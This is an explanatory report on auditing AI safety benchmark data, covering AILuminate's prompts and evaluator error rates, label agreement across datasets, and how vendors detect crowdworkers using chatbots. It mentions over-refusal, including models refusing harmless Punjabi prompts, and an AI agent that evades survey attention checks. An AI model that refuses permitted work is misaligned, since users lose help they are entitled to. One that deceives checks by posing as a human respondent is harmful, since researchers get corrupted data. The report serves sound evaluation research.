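After delivery, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism. Their samples covered English and the French, Hindi and Chinese sets that the suppliers were also preparing. The volunteers made at most 750 checks, equal to about 3% of the English prompts alone. Ghosh and colleagues report that all the suppliers generally met the quality criteria, but don't say how many prompts failed.

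A realism check can catch prompts that no real person would send, such as a request for help poisoning someone that is written in corporate jargon. Even a small sample will reveal a common fault. If 5% of a supplier's prompts were obviously artificial, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

But a reader can't tell who wrote a realistic prompt, and repetition is hard to notice in a small sample. Suppose one writer made 100 of the 24,000 prompts from a single template, and each volunteer read 40 English prompts at random. Each volunteer would have about a 1% chance of seeing at least two of those 100. If the volunteers combined their samples, the chance would rise to about 71%, but someone would still have to notice that the prompts were similar.

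MLCommons also compared the vendors' prompt lengths and plotted each vendor's prompts by meaning. Such a plot can show that a vendor has neglected a topic, but a hundred near-identical prompts among thousands of points would be easy to miss.

Judging realism can also require local knowledge, because a reader without it might accept a translated insult that nobody in India would use. The main suppliers' Hindi prompts relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. MLCommons therefore commissioned the Indian organization Tattle Civic Tech to write 1,000 Hindi prompts about hate and 1,000 about sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists.

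As with MASK's private examples, keeping the official set secret doesn't hide the suppliers' habits, because MLCommons drew the practice set at random from the same pool. Ghosh and colleagues don't mention whether it kept all the variants of a seed together. If it didn't, some practice prompts will be variants of the same seeds as prompts in the official set. According to the appendix, developers may also receive the prompts when MLCommons sends them to a model for testing.

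### The human labels behind AILuminate's grades

A group of language models grades the responses for AILuminate. To get training data for these models, MLCommons hired two companies to label a sample of responses. Three raters judged whether each response violated the standard, and the majority decided.

Ghosh and colleagues don't report how often the raters agreed or what the evaluator's error rates were. MLCommons keeps the evaluator's models and their training data secret so that developers can't use the evaluator as a filter to get a perfect score, but it could publish the error rates without revealing either. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the raters need clearer instructions, more frequent meetings and more ratings per response.

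The researchers consider the evaluator the largest source of error in the scores, and say the resulting uncertainty can span several grades. They designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it has a high false-alarm rate, but a checklist in the appendix marks a low false-alarm rate as achieved.

Every grade except the highest depends on the ratio of a model's score to a reference model's score. Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms affect the grades much less because they raise both scores, but raising both also pushes the ratio toward 1. Suppose the evaluator wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses and misses no violations. A reference model with a true violation rate of 1% would score about 3.0%, and a model with a true rate of 0.2% would score about 2.2%. The second model's true ratio of 0.2 would earn a "Very Good", but its measured ratio of 0.74 earns only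 a "Good". An "Excellent" requires a score of 0.1% or less, which even a flawless model would miss because the evaluator would flag about 2% of its responses.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scored AILuminate and 25 other benchmarks on how well they guard against 57 possible failures, and found significant risks in all 26. AILuminate earned points for keeping its evaluator secret and for not letting developers run the test whenever they like. Six of the paper's 11 authors also worked on AILuminate, so this was not an outside review. The scores are based on public documentation, so a benchmark can get credit for prohibiting a practice even if its writers ignore the rule.

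### Error rates for a later evaluator

MLCommons says AILuminate now has results for French as well as English. The consortium has also released a draft jailbreak benchmark, with a new evaluator and published error rates. In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested five candidate evaluators on 921 items with reference labels. The one they chose missed 17.1% of violating responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable ones. Another candidate wrongly flagged only 1.3% but missed 84.8% of the violations. On the benchmark's page, MLCommons warns that the error rates aren't yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

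Goel and colleagues gave 39 models ordinary prompts and then the same prompts rewritten as attacks. On average, the evaluator flagged 20.1% of responses to the ordinary prompts and 39.9% of responses to the attacks. On the reference items, which the researchers had altered using the attack techniques, the evaluator wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses and flagged violations even more often. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 29.7% of responses to the ordinary prompts, so its false-alarm rate on them must have been lower. Some of the apparent 20-point drop in safety may therefore come from additional false alarms on attacks.

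### When chatbots won't write harmful prompts

An annotator who asks a chatbot for harmful prompts may get a refusal, and might then ask for something milder and submit that. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. The prompts included a request for slogans opposing women's education, and a quarter were harmless. An LLM judge classified 27% of Claude Sonnet 4's responses and 16% of GPT-4o Mini's as refusals.

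*Beyond English and Evasion* argues that LLM-written attacks reflect the model's training and lack the inventiveness of real users, and that LLMs struggle with Chinese underground slang and tricks with characters. The paper doesn't test these claims by comparing human and LLM prompts. Survey research by Zhang, Xu and Alvero offers some indirect support, since LLM-written answers were more positive than human ones and contained less dehumanizing language. Neither source shows how much milder an annotator's prompts become with a chatbot's help.

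Automated prompts aren't always mild, however. The company PRISM Eval built a tool that repeatedly adjusts its attacks to the model it is testing. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the attacks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. But an annotator in a hurry is more likely to use an ordinary chatbot than a specialized attack tool.

Mild prompts can make a model look safer or more dangerous, depending on what the benchmark counts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 supposedly harmful prompts are so mild that a model should answer them, and the model answers all 200 without causing harm. It refuses 95% of the other 800 and gives harmful answers to the rest. Including the mild prompts lowers its refusal rate from 95% to 76%, which makes it look more dangerous, but also lowers its rate of harmful answers from 5% to 4%, which makes it look safer.

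- A benchmark that counts harmful responses, as AILuminate does, would report a rate of 4% instead of 5%.
- A benchmark that counts refusals would report a rate of 76% instead of 95%.

Refusals could also affect labeling. If a chatbot won't assess the most graphic responses, an annotator who relies on it has to judge them without it or guess. The most dangerous material would then have the least reliable labels, though this too is an inference.

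### Patterns that give away the answer

A model can do well on a refusal benchmark without understanding the requests if the topic or wording predicts the correct response. In ChiSafe-PAS, 1,544 prompts have complete labels indicating whether a model should refuse, redirect the user or respond normally. All 501 prompts about drugs are labeled "refuse", and all 397 satirical prompts are labeled "redirect". A model that identified only the topic and gave the most common response for each would be right on 1,277 prompts, or 83%, without ever having to distinguish a drug buyer from a worried parent asking what a slang word means.

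Templates create the same problem with wording. A model could learn to refuse anything that follows the insult template Anthropic's crowdworkers reused. From AILuminate's prompts, it could learn to refuse anyone who claims to be an AI safety researcher, which might improve its score but would leave real researchers with less help.

Harmless prompts with similar wording would expose this kind of shortcut. On IndicSafe, a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. In a test with only harmful prompts, a tendency to refuse requests in Punjabi would have improved the model's score. Neither *Beyond English and Evasion* nor Ghosh and colleagues report a model exploiting such a pattern, so the risk is an inference from the benchmarks' design.

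### How different datasets checked their labels

*BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset for safety training, not a benchmark, but it reports agreement figures for a large group of crowdworkers. The questions came from Anthropic's red-teaming data and one other source, and a small language model answered them. The table compares this approach with those of three benchmarks.

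| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who labeled the data | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Mainly Anthropic's crowdworkers | More than 70 crowdworkers, with a quality control department | 81.7% between crowdworkers on "safe" or "unsafe" |
| AILuminate 1.0 | Three suppliers | Three raters per sampled response, from two companies | None in the paper |
| IndicSafe | Researchers, with native speakers as translators | GPT-4o, with 18 employees checking 5% | Kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and people |
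| ChiSafe-PAS | One student | The same student, with a lead annotator reviewing | None |

The BeaverTails figure corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63, because 55% of the labels were "unsafe" and chance agreement was therefore about 51%. When the crowdworkers ranked responses by harmlessness, they agreed only 60.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. Some of that agreement was automatic, since the rules required a "safe" response to rank above an "unsafe" one. The abstract calls the crowdworkers' rankings "expert" comparisons. In a smaller version of the dataset, only one crowdworker labeled each item, so a buyer can't calculate agreement.

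In IndicSafe, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators more on harmful instructions (kappa 0.71) than on deliberately ambiguous prompts (0.56). The label definitions may have added to the disagreement, because an appropriate refusal could count as either "safe" or "refusal". In the published examples, GPT-4o labeled a response that discouraged arson "safe" and one that declined to teach shoplifting "refusal". A model's refusal rate therefore depends partly on which label the judge chooses when both fit.

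Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also checked GPT-4o's labels on 400 responses and found that it had labeled 33 unsafe responses "safe" and 15 harmless ones "unsafe". AILuminate's evaluator mostly makes the opposite error, labeling harmless responses "unsafe", so the two benchmarks' unsafe rates aren't comparable.

ChiSafe-PAS has no agreement figure because the lead annotator checked the student's labels instead of labeling the prompts independently. Small teams like this one have an advantage over a vendor's anonymous workforce because the researchers know who did the work. But the paper acknowledges that the benchmark depends on one person's knowledge of slang and ideas about harm.

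### Borderline items

People agree less about items close to the line between safe and unsafe. *BabelSafe* had ten crowdworkers judge each item in its validation sample. Their labels matched the LLM-generated ones 88.1% of the time for simple requests, but only 72.6% for responses designed to be close to that line. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers relabeled 84 responses on which an automated evaluator had disagreed with the original human label. Without seeing either verdict, they reversed 18 of the human labels, some in each direction.

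A wrong label on a borderline prompt affects both error rates in a refusal benchmark. Suppose a model is tested on 450 clearly harmful prompts, 450 clearly harmless ones and 100 borderline ones. It answers nine of the clearly harmful prompts and refuses nine of the clearly harmless ones and half of the borderline ones.

| Label on the borderline prompts | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
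|---|---|---|
| "Harmful" | 59 of 550 (10.7%) | 9 of 450 (2.0%) |
| "Harmless" | 9 of 450 (2.0%) | 59 of 550 (10.7%) |

The model's responses are the same in both rows, but it looks too permissive in one and too cautious in the other, so a developer who trusted the incorrect labels would try to fix the wrong problem.

Annotators on different projects can give the same response opposite labels even when they all follow their instructions. AILuminate instructs annotators to assume benign intent in ambiguous cases and to flag the hardest ones for review, while IndicSafe instructs them to choose "unsafe" if a response feels 60/40 unsafe.

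### Legitimate disagreement about harm

Some disagreements about harm aren't mistakes. *Beyond English and Evasion* describes its labels as cultural judgments, not universal truths, and its guidelines acknowledge that reasonable practitioners might disagree in some cases. In one satirical prompt, a user asks for a fable, without real names, about the recent actions of people at the "up-there table". The benchmark's expected response is to redirect the user. Someone who values political satire could reasonably argue that the model should write the fable, especially since the paper says that satire isn't harmful.

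A majority vote hides this kind of disagreement. Suppose 60% of qualified people consider a response unacceptable. A panel of three chosen at random would vote "unacceptable" about 65% of the time. Two separate panels would reach different verdicts 46% of the time, even if every member read carefully, so the delivered label would depend heavily on who was working that day.

AILuminate tries to reduce the problem by telling annotators to follow the written policy regardless of their personal views. This gives them a common standard, but someone still has to choose the policy. For medical advice, for example, annotators check for a disclaimer but not whether the advice is true, so a response with a dangerously wrong dose can pass if it also suggests seeing a doctor. The guidelines follow American cultural norms, and MLCommons held no public comment period on them.

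Other disagreements come from differences in expertise. MLCommons asked a psychiatry group at Stanford to evaluate responses about suicide and self-harm, because specialists may recognize dangers that ordinary annotators miss. If two crowdworkers disagreed with one psychiatrist about such a response, a majority vote would discard the best-informed opinion.

A buyer can preserve this information by asking the vendor for every annotator's label and reasons, not just the majority label. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a future version of AILuminate could use a graded safety scale instead of a yes-or-no label.

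## Checks made while the work is being done

A buyer who discovers bad work after delivery may have to pay for it twice, so vendors try to catch problems while annotators are still working. The table lists the main checks, roughly from the least to the most intrusive. Almost none of the measurements come from vendors' own projects, and the same is true of the estimates of LLM use.

| Check | What the vendor learns | What it can catch |
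|---|---|---|
| Instructions and contract terms | Nothing, unless annotators admit to breaking them | Nothing directly |
| Gold questions and attention checks | Whether annotators get known items right | Guessing and skimming |
| Timing | How long each task takes | Rushing and some chatbot use |
| Disabled copy and paste | Nothing | Nothing, but it makes chatbot use and copying harder |
| Keystroke and paste logs | How the text got onto the page | Chatbot use and copied text |
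| Identity checks | Who holds the account | Rented, sold and duplicate accounts |
| Screen monitoring | What is on the work computer | Chatbot use and answer sharing on that computer |
| Human reviewers and AI-text detectors | What the finished work looks like | AI-written text and, for reviewers, careless or repeated work |

### Asking annotators not to use AI

A written ban costs almost nothing, and a vendor needs one before it can fairly dismiss anyone for using a chatbot. The best test of such bans is the second round of *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, which randomly split 720 Prolific workers into nine groups. Everyone summarized a medical abstract for £10 an hour. Some workers got no request about AI, some read an indirect request to use their own words, and some read a direct one that told them not to use ChatGPT or other AI and said the researchers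 would be monitoring. The researchers combined each version with one of three formats: ordinary text, an image of the text, or a page that disabled copying and pasting. A classifier then estimated the rate of LLM use in each group:

| Request | Ordinary text | Text as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

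The strictest combinations of measures nearly halved LLM use, but about one worker in six still used an LLM. Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences between groups mean little. Across all groups, the indirect request was the only measure without a statistically significant effect.

The direct request may have changed what workers admitted more than what they did. Among those with ordinary text, the share who admitted using AI fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while the classifier's estimate of AI use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%.

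Workers who read the direct request also kept 5.8% fewer of the abstract's essential keywords, according to the final version of the paper. The result was similar when the researchers counted only summaries that looked human-written. They suspect that these workers were reluctant to reuse phrases from the abstract. The keyword measure favors copied phrases, so it may overstate the loss of quality.

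Xu and Malkin also tried directly asking participants in their drone survey on Prolific not to use LLMs. Suspected LLM use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The request had a clearer effect on browser agents. Claude's agent refused to complete the survey in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's completed it in seven of 30.

Researchers who commission crowdwork rely heavily on such requests. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen LLM use in their data, and 31 of them had taken precautions against it. Of those 31, 67.7% had warned workers about LLM use, 61.3% had included attention checks, 32.3% had disabled copying and pasting, and 19.4% had added CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots. All 31 saw LLM use anyway, but these figures leave out researchers whose precautions worked. Of the ten who had expected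 LLM use but done nothing, half were unsure what to do.

### Gold questions against a capable model

Gold questions are good at catching people who guess. If the pass mark is 18 out of 20 yes-or-no questions, someone who clicks at random has about a 0.02% chance of passing.

They are much worse at catching someone who copies a good model. If the model is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance of getting at least 18 right is:

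0.95²⁰ + (20 × 0.95¹⁹ × 0.05) + (190 × 0.95¹⁸ × 0.05²) ≈ 92%

A careful annotator who is right 90% of the time has only a 68% chance of passing, so this check would dismiss honest annotators more often than copiers. Lowering the pass mark to 16 raises that chance to 96% and still rejects more than 99% of people who click at random, but nearly every copier passes too.

A vendor could instead use questions that people get right and models get wrong. These are hard to find and may stop working when a new model comes out. They also don't help if annotators have shared the gold questions with each other.

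### Automated respondents

Attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, have the same weakness. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes surveys by itself using o4-mini, an older OpenAI model. The program keeps up a fictional identity, remembers its earlier answers and imitates human typing. It took 20 different attention checks 300 times each and passed all but ten of the 6,000 trials (99.8%).

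To expose bots, some surveys include tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as translating a text into Mandarin. Westwood's program declined 97.7% of these tasks. It hid its general knowledge less well, correctly naming 74.8% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistic for a typical person.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing the checks in one survey is much easier than staying on a managed platform, where a bot would need a verified identity and a believable history. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their argument is also weaker for contract work, because an annotator who has already passed the vendor's identity checks can hand tasks to an AI agent, which then works under a real person's name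 and history.

AI agents still seem rare on most survey platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a 2026 study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses on Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were much worse than those from real AI agents, so they probably came from older scripted bots.

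The study used Prolific's detection tool. Prolific says that in a test, the tool caught all 125 surveys that agents completed and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. Westwood points out that outsiders can't verify this because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. Even if the figures are right, zero false alarms in 124 surveys is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.4%.

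The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports higher figures from another test, which flagged about 2% of verified humans, but 6% of respondents on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. Westwood also disputes CloudResearch's claim that it can identify agents with nearly 100% accuracy.

### Timing

A time record is strong evidence of a shortcut only when the pace is impossible. For the Prolific experiment, the researchers set upper limits of 400 words a minute for reading and 80 for typing. At those speeds, reading a 400-word abstract and typing a 100-word summary takes two minutes and 15 seconds, so someone who finishes in one minute can't have done both.

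When people work at ordinary speeds, the evidence conflicts on whether LLM users are faster or slower. Workers in the Prolific experiment who admitted to using an LLM finished 21.9% faster than the others. In the drone survey, Xu and Malkin found that suspected LLM users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Time records are easy to collect, but a vendor that looks only for fast work would miss many people who use chatbots.

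### Disabling copy and paste

In the Prolific experiment, disabling copy and paste on its own lowered estimated LLM use only slightly, from 27.6% to 24.1%. Xu and Malkin disabled pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used an LLM. They flagged far more, 83.7%, when pasting was possible, but they used a different detection method for that figure.

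Many of these participants gave useless answers instead. Xu and Malkin judged 29.4% of the responses low quality, including one that answered a question about data policies with "traffic jam". Another 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, which suggests that some people had disabled the page's scripts. A vendor that blocks pasting may therefore get careless answers in place of AI-written ones. It also loses the paste records that could have identified chatbot users, and makes it harder for a careful annotator to look up a claim. Xu and Malkin recommend letting people paste and recording when they do.

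### Keystroke and paste logs

Logs record whether text appeared all at once or one letter at a time. In the first round of the Prolific study, the classifier marked 55% of summaries as synthetic when the worker had copied text and 9% when the worker hadn't. But a single paste proves little, since 30.7% of participants in Xu and Malkin's main groups copied or pasted something at least once. Frequent browser tab switching was a poor signal by itself, with many false positives and false negatives.

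For *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI agents through the same survey 40 times each. No single check caught all nine. Paste logs caught two commercial agents every time but never caught the other seven. Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor seems, always caught another two. An instruction hidden in the page caught only the five agents that used an open-source browser tool. The agents' written answers differed from human answers much more than their timing or multiple-choice answers did, so agents are harder to detect for vendors that collect only labels.

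Keystroke logs are also weak evidence of whether someone has retyped a chatbot's answer. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) reports a negligible difference in typing rhythm between composing a text and transcribing one.

Prolific sells a check for AI use based on more than 15 behaviors, including pasting and tab switching. The company says 98.7% of the answers the check flagged in testing involved AI, and that it wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest answers. The first figure depends on how common AI use is. If only 2% of answers involved AI and the check caught them all, about 23% of its flags would be false alarms.

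The check covers only free-text questions, so it can't show whether a chatbot chose an "unsafe" label. Prolific also warns against using it for tasks that require outside research, which include many fact-checking tasks, because honest workers then have good reasons to paste text and switch tabs.

### Identity checks

Identity checks address rented and duplicate accounts, which the other checks mostly miss. Prolific verifies identity documents and phone numbers. According to its *Product Updates*, it also makes unannounced video checks and gives people one hour to respond. Those who fail are suspended immediately, and those who miss the deadline must repeat the entire sign-up process. Prolific doesn't report there how many rented accounts this catches or how many honest people miss the deadline because they are away from their computers.

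Checking participants' internet addresses is less intrusive and can also help. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. Related addresses could indicate coordination, but people in one household can also share an address.

Leib Litman, a psychologist and cofounder of CloudResearch, investigated Mechanical Turk accounts with a history of poor data by showing their users pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English. Many Indians call an eggplant a brinjal, for example. According to the Association for Psychological Science, 96% of these users chose the Indian names. Litman's team then invited suspicious participants to video interviews and found that many supposed bots were people abroad with limited English. For a safety dataset, a similar test could show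 whether someone labeling Italian insults knows everyday Italian. Using it as proof of fraud would be unfair, though, because people who move abroad keep their vocabulary.

Even a successful video check doesn't show who does the work afterward.

### Screen monitoring

Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording only as a last resort and acknowledge that people could still get around it. They didn't test it, and none of the studies above measured how much it reduces LLM use. In principle, a recording lets a vendor distinguish a forbidden chatbot from a permitted search engine, which a paste log can't do reliably. It works for labels as well as text. But it doesn't capture what someone does on a second device, and someone has to review the recordings.

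The recordings are also a liability if they leak, because an annotator who works at home may have a bank statement or a message from a doctor on the same screen as the task. After the Mercor breach, contractors filed at least seven class actions. They allege that the stolen data included screenshots of their computers, recorded job interviews and facial biometrics, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They also accuse Mercor of sharing monitoring data with clients.

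### AI-text detectors

The best detectors are now very accurate on long English texts. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested them on more than 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each recognized 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works for Pangram. Vendors told reviewers on OpenAI projects that all detectors are unreliable, but that is no longer true for long English texts.

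Annotators' work is often much shorter than the documents in that study, which averaged 751 words. A test prompt may have 20 words, and a bare label contains no text to analyze. Detectors usually come with a recommended minimum length, and the detection company Turnitin suggests 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

Mixed authorship is another difficulty. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the text, the best model in the study by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues identified the AI prose 81% of the time. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini improve the wording of research abstracts. The detectors GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After the rewording, Pangram flagged 64% of them and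 GPTZero 38%. The researchers then ran all the AI versions through a "humanizer", a program that disguises AI text, and the detectors missed more than 96%. An annotator who openly polishes their grammar with AI can therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who disguises a fully generated answer.

A vendor that uses AI-text detectors can reduce false alarms by acting only on their clearest verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both detectors it tested rarely flagged human essays as AI-written when only an "AI" verdict counted. GPTZero's error rate on human essays rose about tenfold when "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted too.

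AI-text detectors differ widely in how often they wrongly flag people writing in a second language. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. Six detectors flagged at least 88% of the manuscripts as AI-written, and four flagged fewer than 1%. Professional human editing raised the error rates of some detectors and lowered those of others. Scale AI's supervisors, who were told to screen work with ZeroGPT, would have needed to know how often it wrongly flagged their contractors' writing.

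### Reviewers who judge by style

Human reviewers can notice problems that automated checks miss, such as a justification that contradicts its label, but they are less reliable at recognizing AI-written text. In *Detecting the Corruption of Online Questionnaires by Artificial Intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) found that people correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a text 76% of the time.

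Suppose a reviewer is 76% accurate on both human and AI text, and 100 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written. The reviewer would catch 76 of those but also wrongly flag 216 of the 900 human-written ones. Experienced reviewers who see many submissions from each person may do better.

Xu and Malkin had two researchers judge their survey responses. The paste or self-report rules had also flagged 80% of the participants the researchers suspected. The researchers cleared 11 people whom those rules had flagged and suspected six whom the rules had not flagged. The comparison shows that a vendor's choice of method affects who gets accused, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the rules make mistakes too.

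### False accusations

Even a low error rate can harm many honest annotators if a vendor checks every answer. Suppose a check wrongly flags 0.6% of honest answers, the rate Prolific reports for its own check. An honest annotator who writes 100 answers then has a 45% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. If the vendor acts only after three flags, the chance of wrongly acting against that annotator is about 2%. But the errors probably aren't independent. If a person's style or habit of drafting in a separate document triggers the check once, it is likely to do so again, so repeated flags from the same tool can look like stronger evidence than they are.

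Most of the researchers in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues acted on their suspicions. Of the 44 who had seen LLM use, 56.8% excluded the suspect responses, 27.3% kept them with a warning label, and 25.0% set them aside for separate analysis. To deal with the workers, 38.6% rejected their submissions, 38.6% blocked them, and 15.9% withheld payment, while 29.5% took no action against them. Researchers could choose more than one answer. The most common signs of LLM use were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, each named by 63.6%.

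Slow work can also get annotators into trouble. Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding thousands of dollars in pay* describes people who found their accounts suspended when they tried to log in. The vendor told one of them that they had broken at least one of three rules, on credentials, location and speed. The speed rule concerned tasks that took three to four times as long as the benchmark. A careful annotator would find it hard to appeal without knowing which rule was at issue. Scale AI's own records listed workers it had banned by mistake.

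To guard against this, Prolific tells researchers to review mixed results case by case and to look briefly at even the clearest flags before rejecting the work. Workers can dispute a rejection, and Prolific says it never puts an account on hold over these flags without a thorough manual review.

Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the writer's own explanation before punishing anyone. A vendor could similarly ask a flagged annotator to explain a few labels on a call, which takes perhaps 15 minutes of a reviewer's time. It could also decide whether to pay the annotator separately from whether to keep the data. Xu and Malkin paid everyone in their study, including the people they suspected. A vendor that did the same would pay some cheaters, but it could remove doubtful work from a dataset without withholding an honest annotator's wages.

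## Checks made after the data is delivered

After the data is delivered, the buyer can pay other people to redo some of the work and can look for suspicious patterns in the labels and items. The buyer can no longer watch anyone work, and the vendor may not share its logs.

### Blind re-annotation

In blind re-annotation, independent people relabel a sample of items without seeing the original labels. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, used this method to check two LLM judges. Two people relabeled 185 responses. They saw the original request and the scoring rubric, but not which model had written the response or how the judges had labeled it. The sample included five or six responses from each of 36 combinations of model and configuration, so no combination could be left out by chance.

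The main judge matched the final human labels on 182 responses for refusal and on 178 for safety. The safety agreement is less impressive than it looks because few of the responses were unsafe. The reported kappa of 0.78 implies that human labelers marked about 15 responses as unsafe, while the judge flagged about 20, six of them wrongly. A buyer could check a vendor's labels the same way.

Reviewers who can see the original labels may accept too many of them. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, graduate students checked every item after automatic filtering. They changed 165 of the more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk, but only five "safe" or "unsafe" labels. The students decided whether the record of the agent's actions supported the existing label, so they could apparently see that label as they checked. People tend to adopt suggestions, as in the experiment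 by Schroeder and colleagues, so some wrong labels may have survived.

The reviewers also have to work unaided. If they consult the same chatbot as the original annotators, they will confirm its mistakes.

### How many items to check

If a share *d* of the items is bad, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains none of them is:

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If 3% of the items are defective, a random sample of 100 will contain no defective items about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). If 1% are defective, this will happen 37% of the time, and the buyer would need to sample about 300 items to lower that to 5%.

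Checks of delivered labels are often small. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that process both images and text, reports that its human check covered only 20 items. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors 36% of the time. The researchers responded well, though, when a blinded check cast doubt on the labels in the "offensive" category. They repeated the analysis without that category, and the main result changed by at most 0.3 points.

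Finding an error is easier than measuring the error rate. If reviewers find six bad items in a sample of 100, the true rate could be from about 2% to 13%.

A random sample can also miss a weak spot. For *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026), one person labeled 150 responses without seeing the automated judge's labels. The two sets of labels matched on 93 of 100 randomly chosen responses, but on only 15 of 25 from a group where mistakes seemed more likely. Labeling that group required telling a safe answer from a failure to understand the request. Every automated label had a high confidence rating, so a buyer couldn't have found the weak spot by checking only the uncertain ones.

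### Sampling each annotator's work

Misconduct is concentrated in particular annotators, so a buyer needs a sample from each one. Suppose a batch has 10,000 yes-or-no labels, 100 from each of 100 annotators. Six annotators guess and get half their labels wrong, while the other 94 work carefully and get 3% wrong. A random sample of 100 labels would contain about six errors, but it would average only one label per annotator, which is too few to tell a guesser from a careful person who made one mistake.

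If the buyer instead checks five labels from each of the 100 annotators, a guesser has an 81% chance of getting at least two wrong, while a careful annotator has less than a 1% chance. With these 500 checks, the buyer would flag about five of the six guessers and about one honest annotator. Checking another 20 labels from each flagged annotator would clear nearly all the honest ones.

This check works only if the delivered file identifies the annotators, and OpenAI's release of SimpleQA didn't. Even with ID numbers, one person with several accounts will look like several annotators.

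Relabeling checks whether a label is right but not how the annotator arrived at it, so an annotator who copies correct answers from a chatbot will pass.

### Statistical checks on bare labels

Because relabeling is expensive, buyers can first look for suspicious annotators by comparing the labels they already have. In this invented example, four annotators label eight chatbot responses as safe (S) or unsafe (U). Ana and Ben read the responses, while Cy and Dee paste them into a chatbot. The last row shows labels that the buyer gets from a similar chatbot. Response 4 is polite but dangerous, and the chatbots wrongly label it safe.

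| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | S | S | S | U | U | U | U | S |
| Ben | S | S | S | U | U | U | U | U |
| Cy | S | S | S | S | U | U | U | U |
| Dee | S | S | S | S | U | U | U | U |
| Buyer's chatbot | S | S | S | S | U | U | U | U |

The simplest score is output agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Cy and Dee, the copiers, agree on all eight responses, so they look better than Ana and Ben, who agree on seven. Like any raw agreement rate, this score also favors anyone who always gives the most common label.

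Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together:

1. It uses the votes on each item as a first guess at the true label.
2. It compares each annotator's labels with that guess to estimate how often they mistake safe responses for unsafe ones, and the reverse.
3. It recalculates the probable true labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable.
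4. It repeats the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

In the example, response 4 starts as a tie. Because Ana also disagrees with everyone else on response 8, the method gives her less weight and chooses the copiers' label for response 4. It then rates Cy and Dee as perfect.

Correlated agreement is a form of peer prediction that scores two annotators by how often they match on the same item minus how often they match on different items. For yes-or-no labels, the score is normally pₒ − pₑ, the numerator of Cohen's kappa. An annotator who always answers "safe" scores zero. But the copiers, Cy and Dee, still score higher (1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50) than Ana and Ben (0.875 − 0.50 = 0.375).

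Zhang and colleagues developed a conditioned version of correlated agreement, which measures whether two annotators agree more than an LLM's answers would predict. The buyer groups the items by the LLM's label, calculates correlated agreement within each group, and averages the results, weighted by group size.

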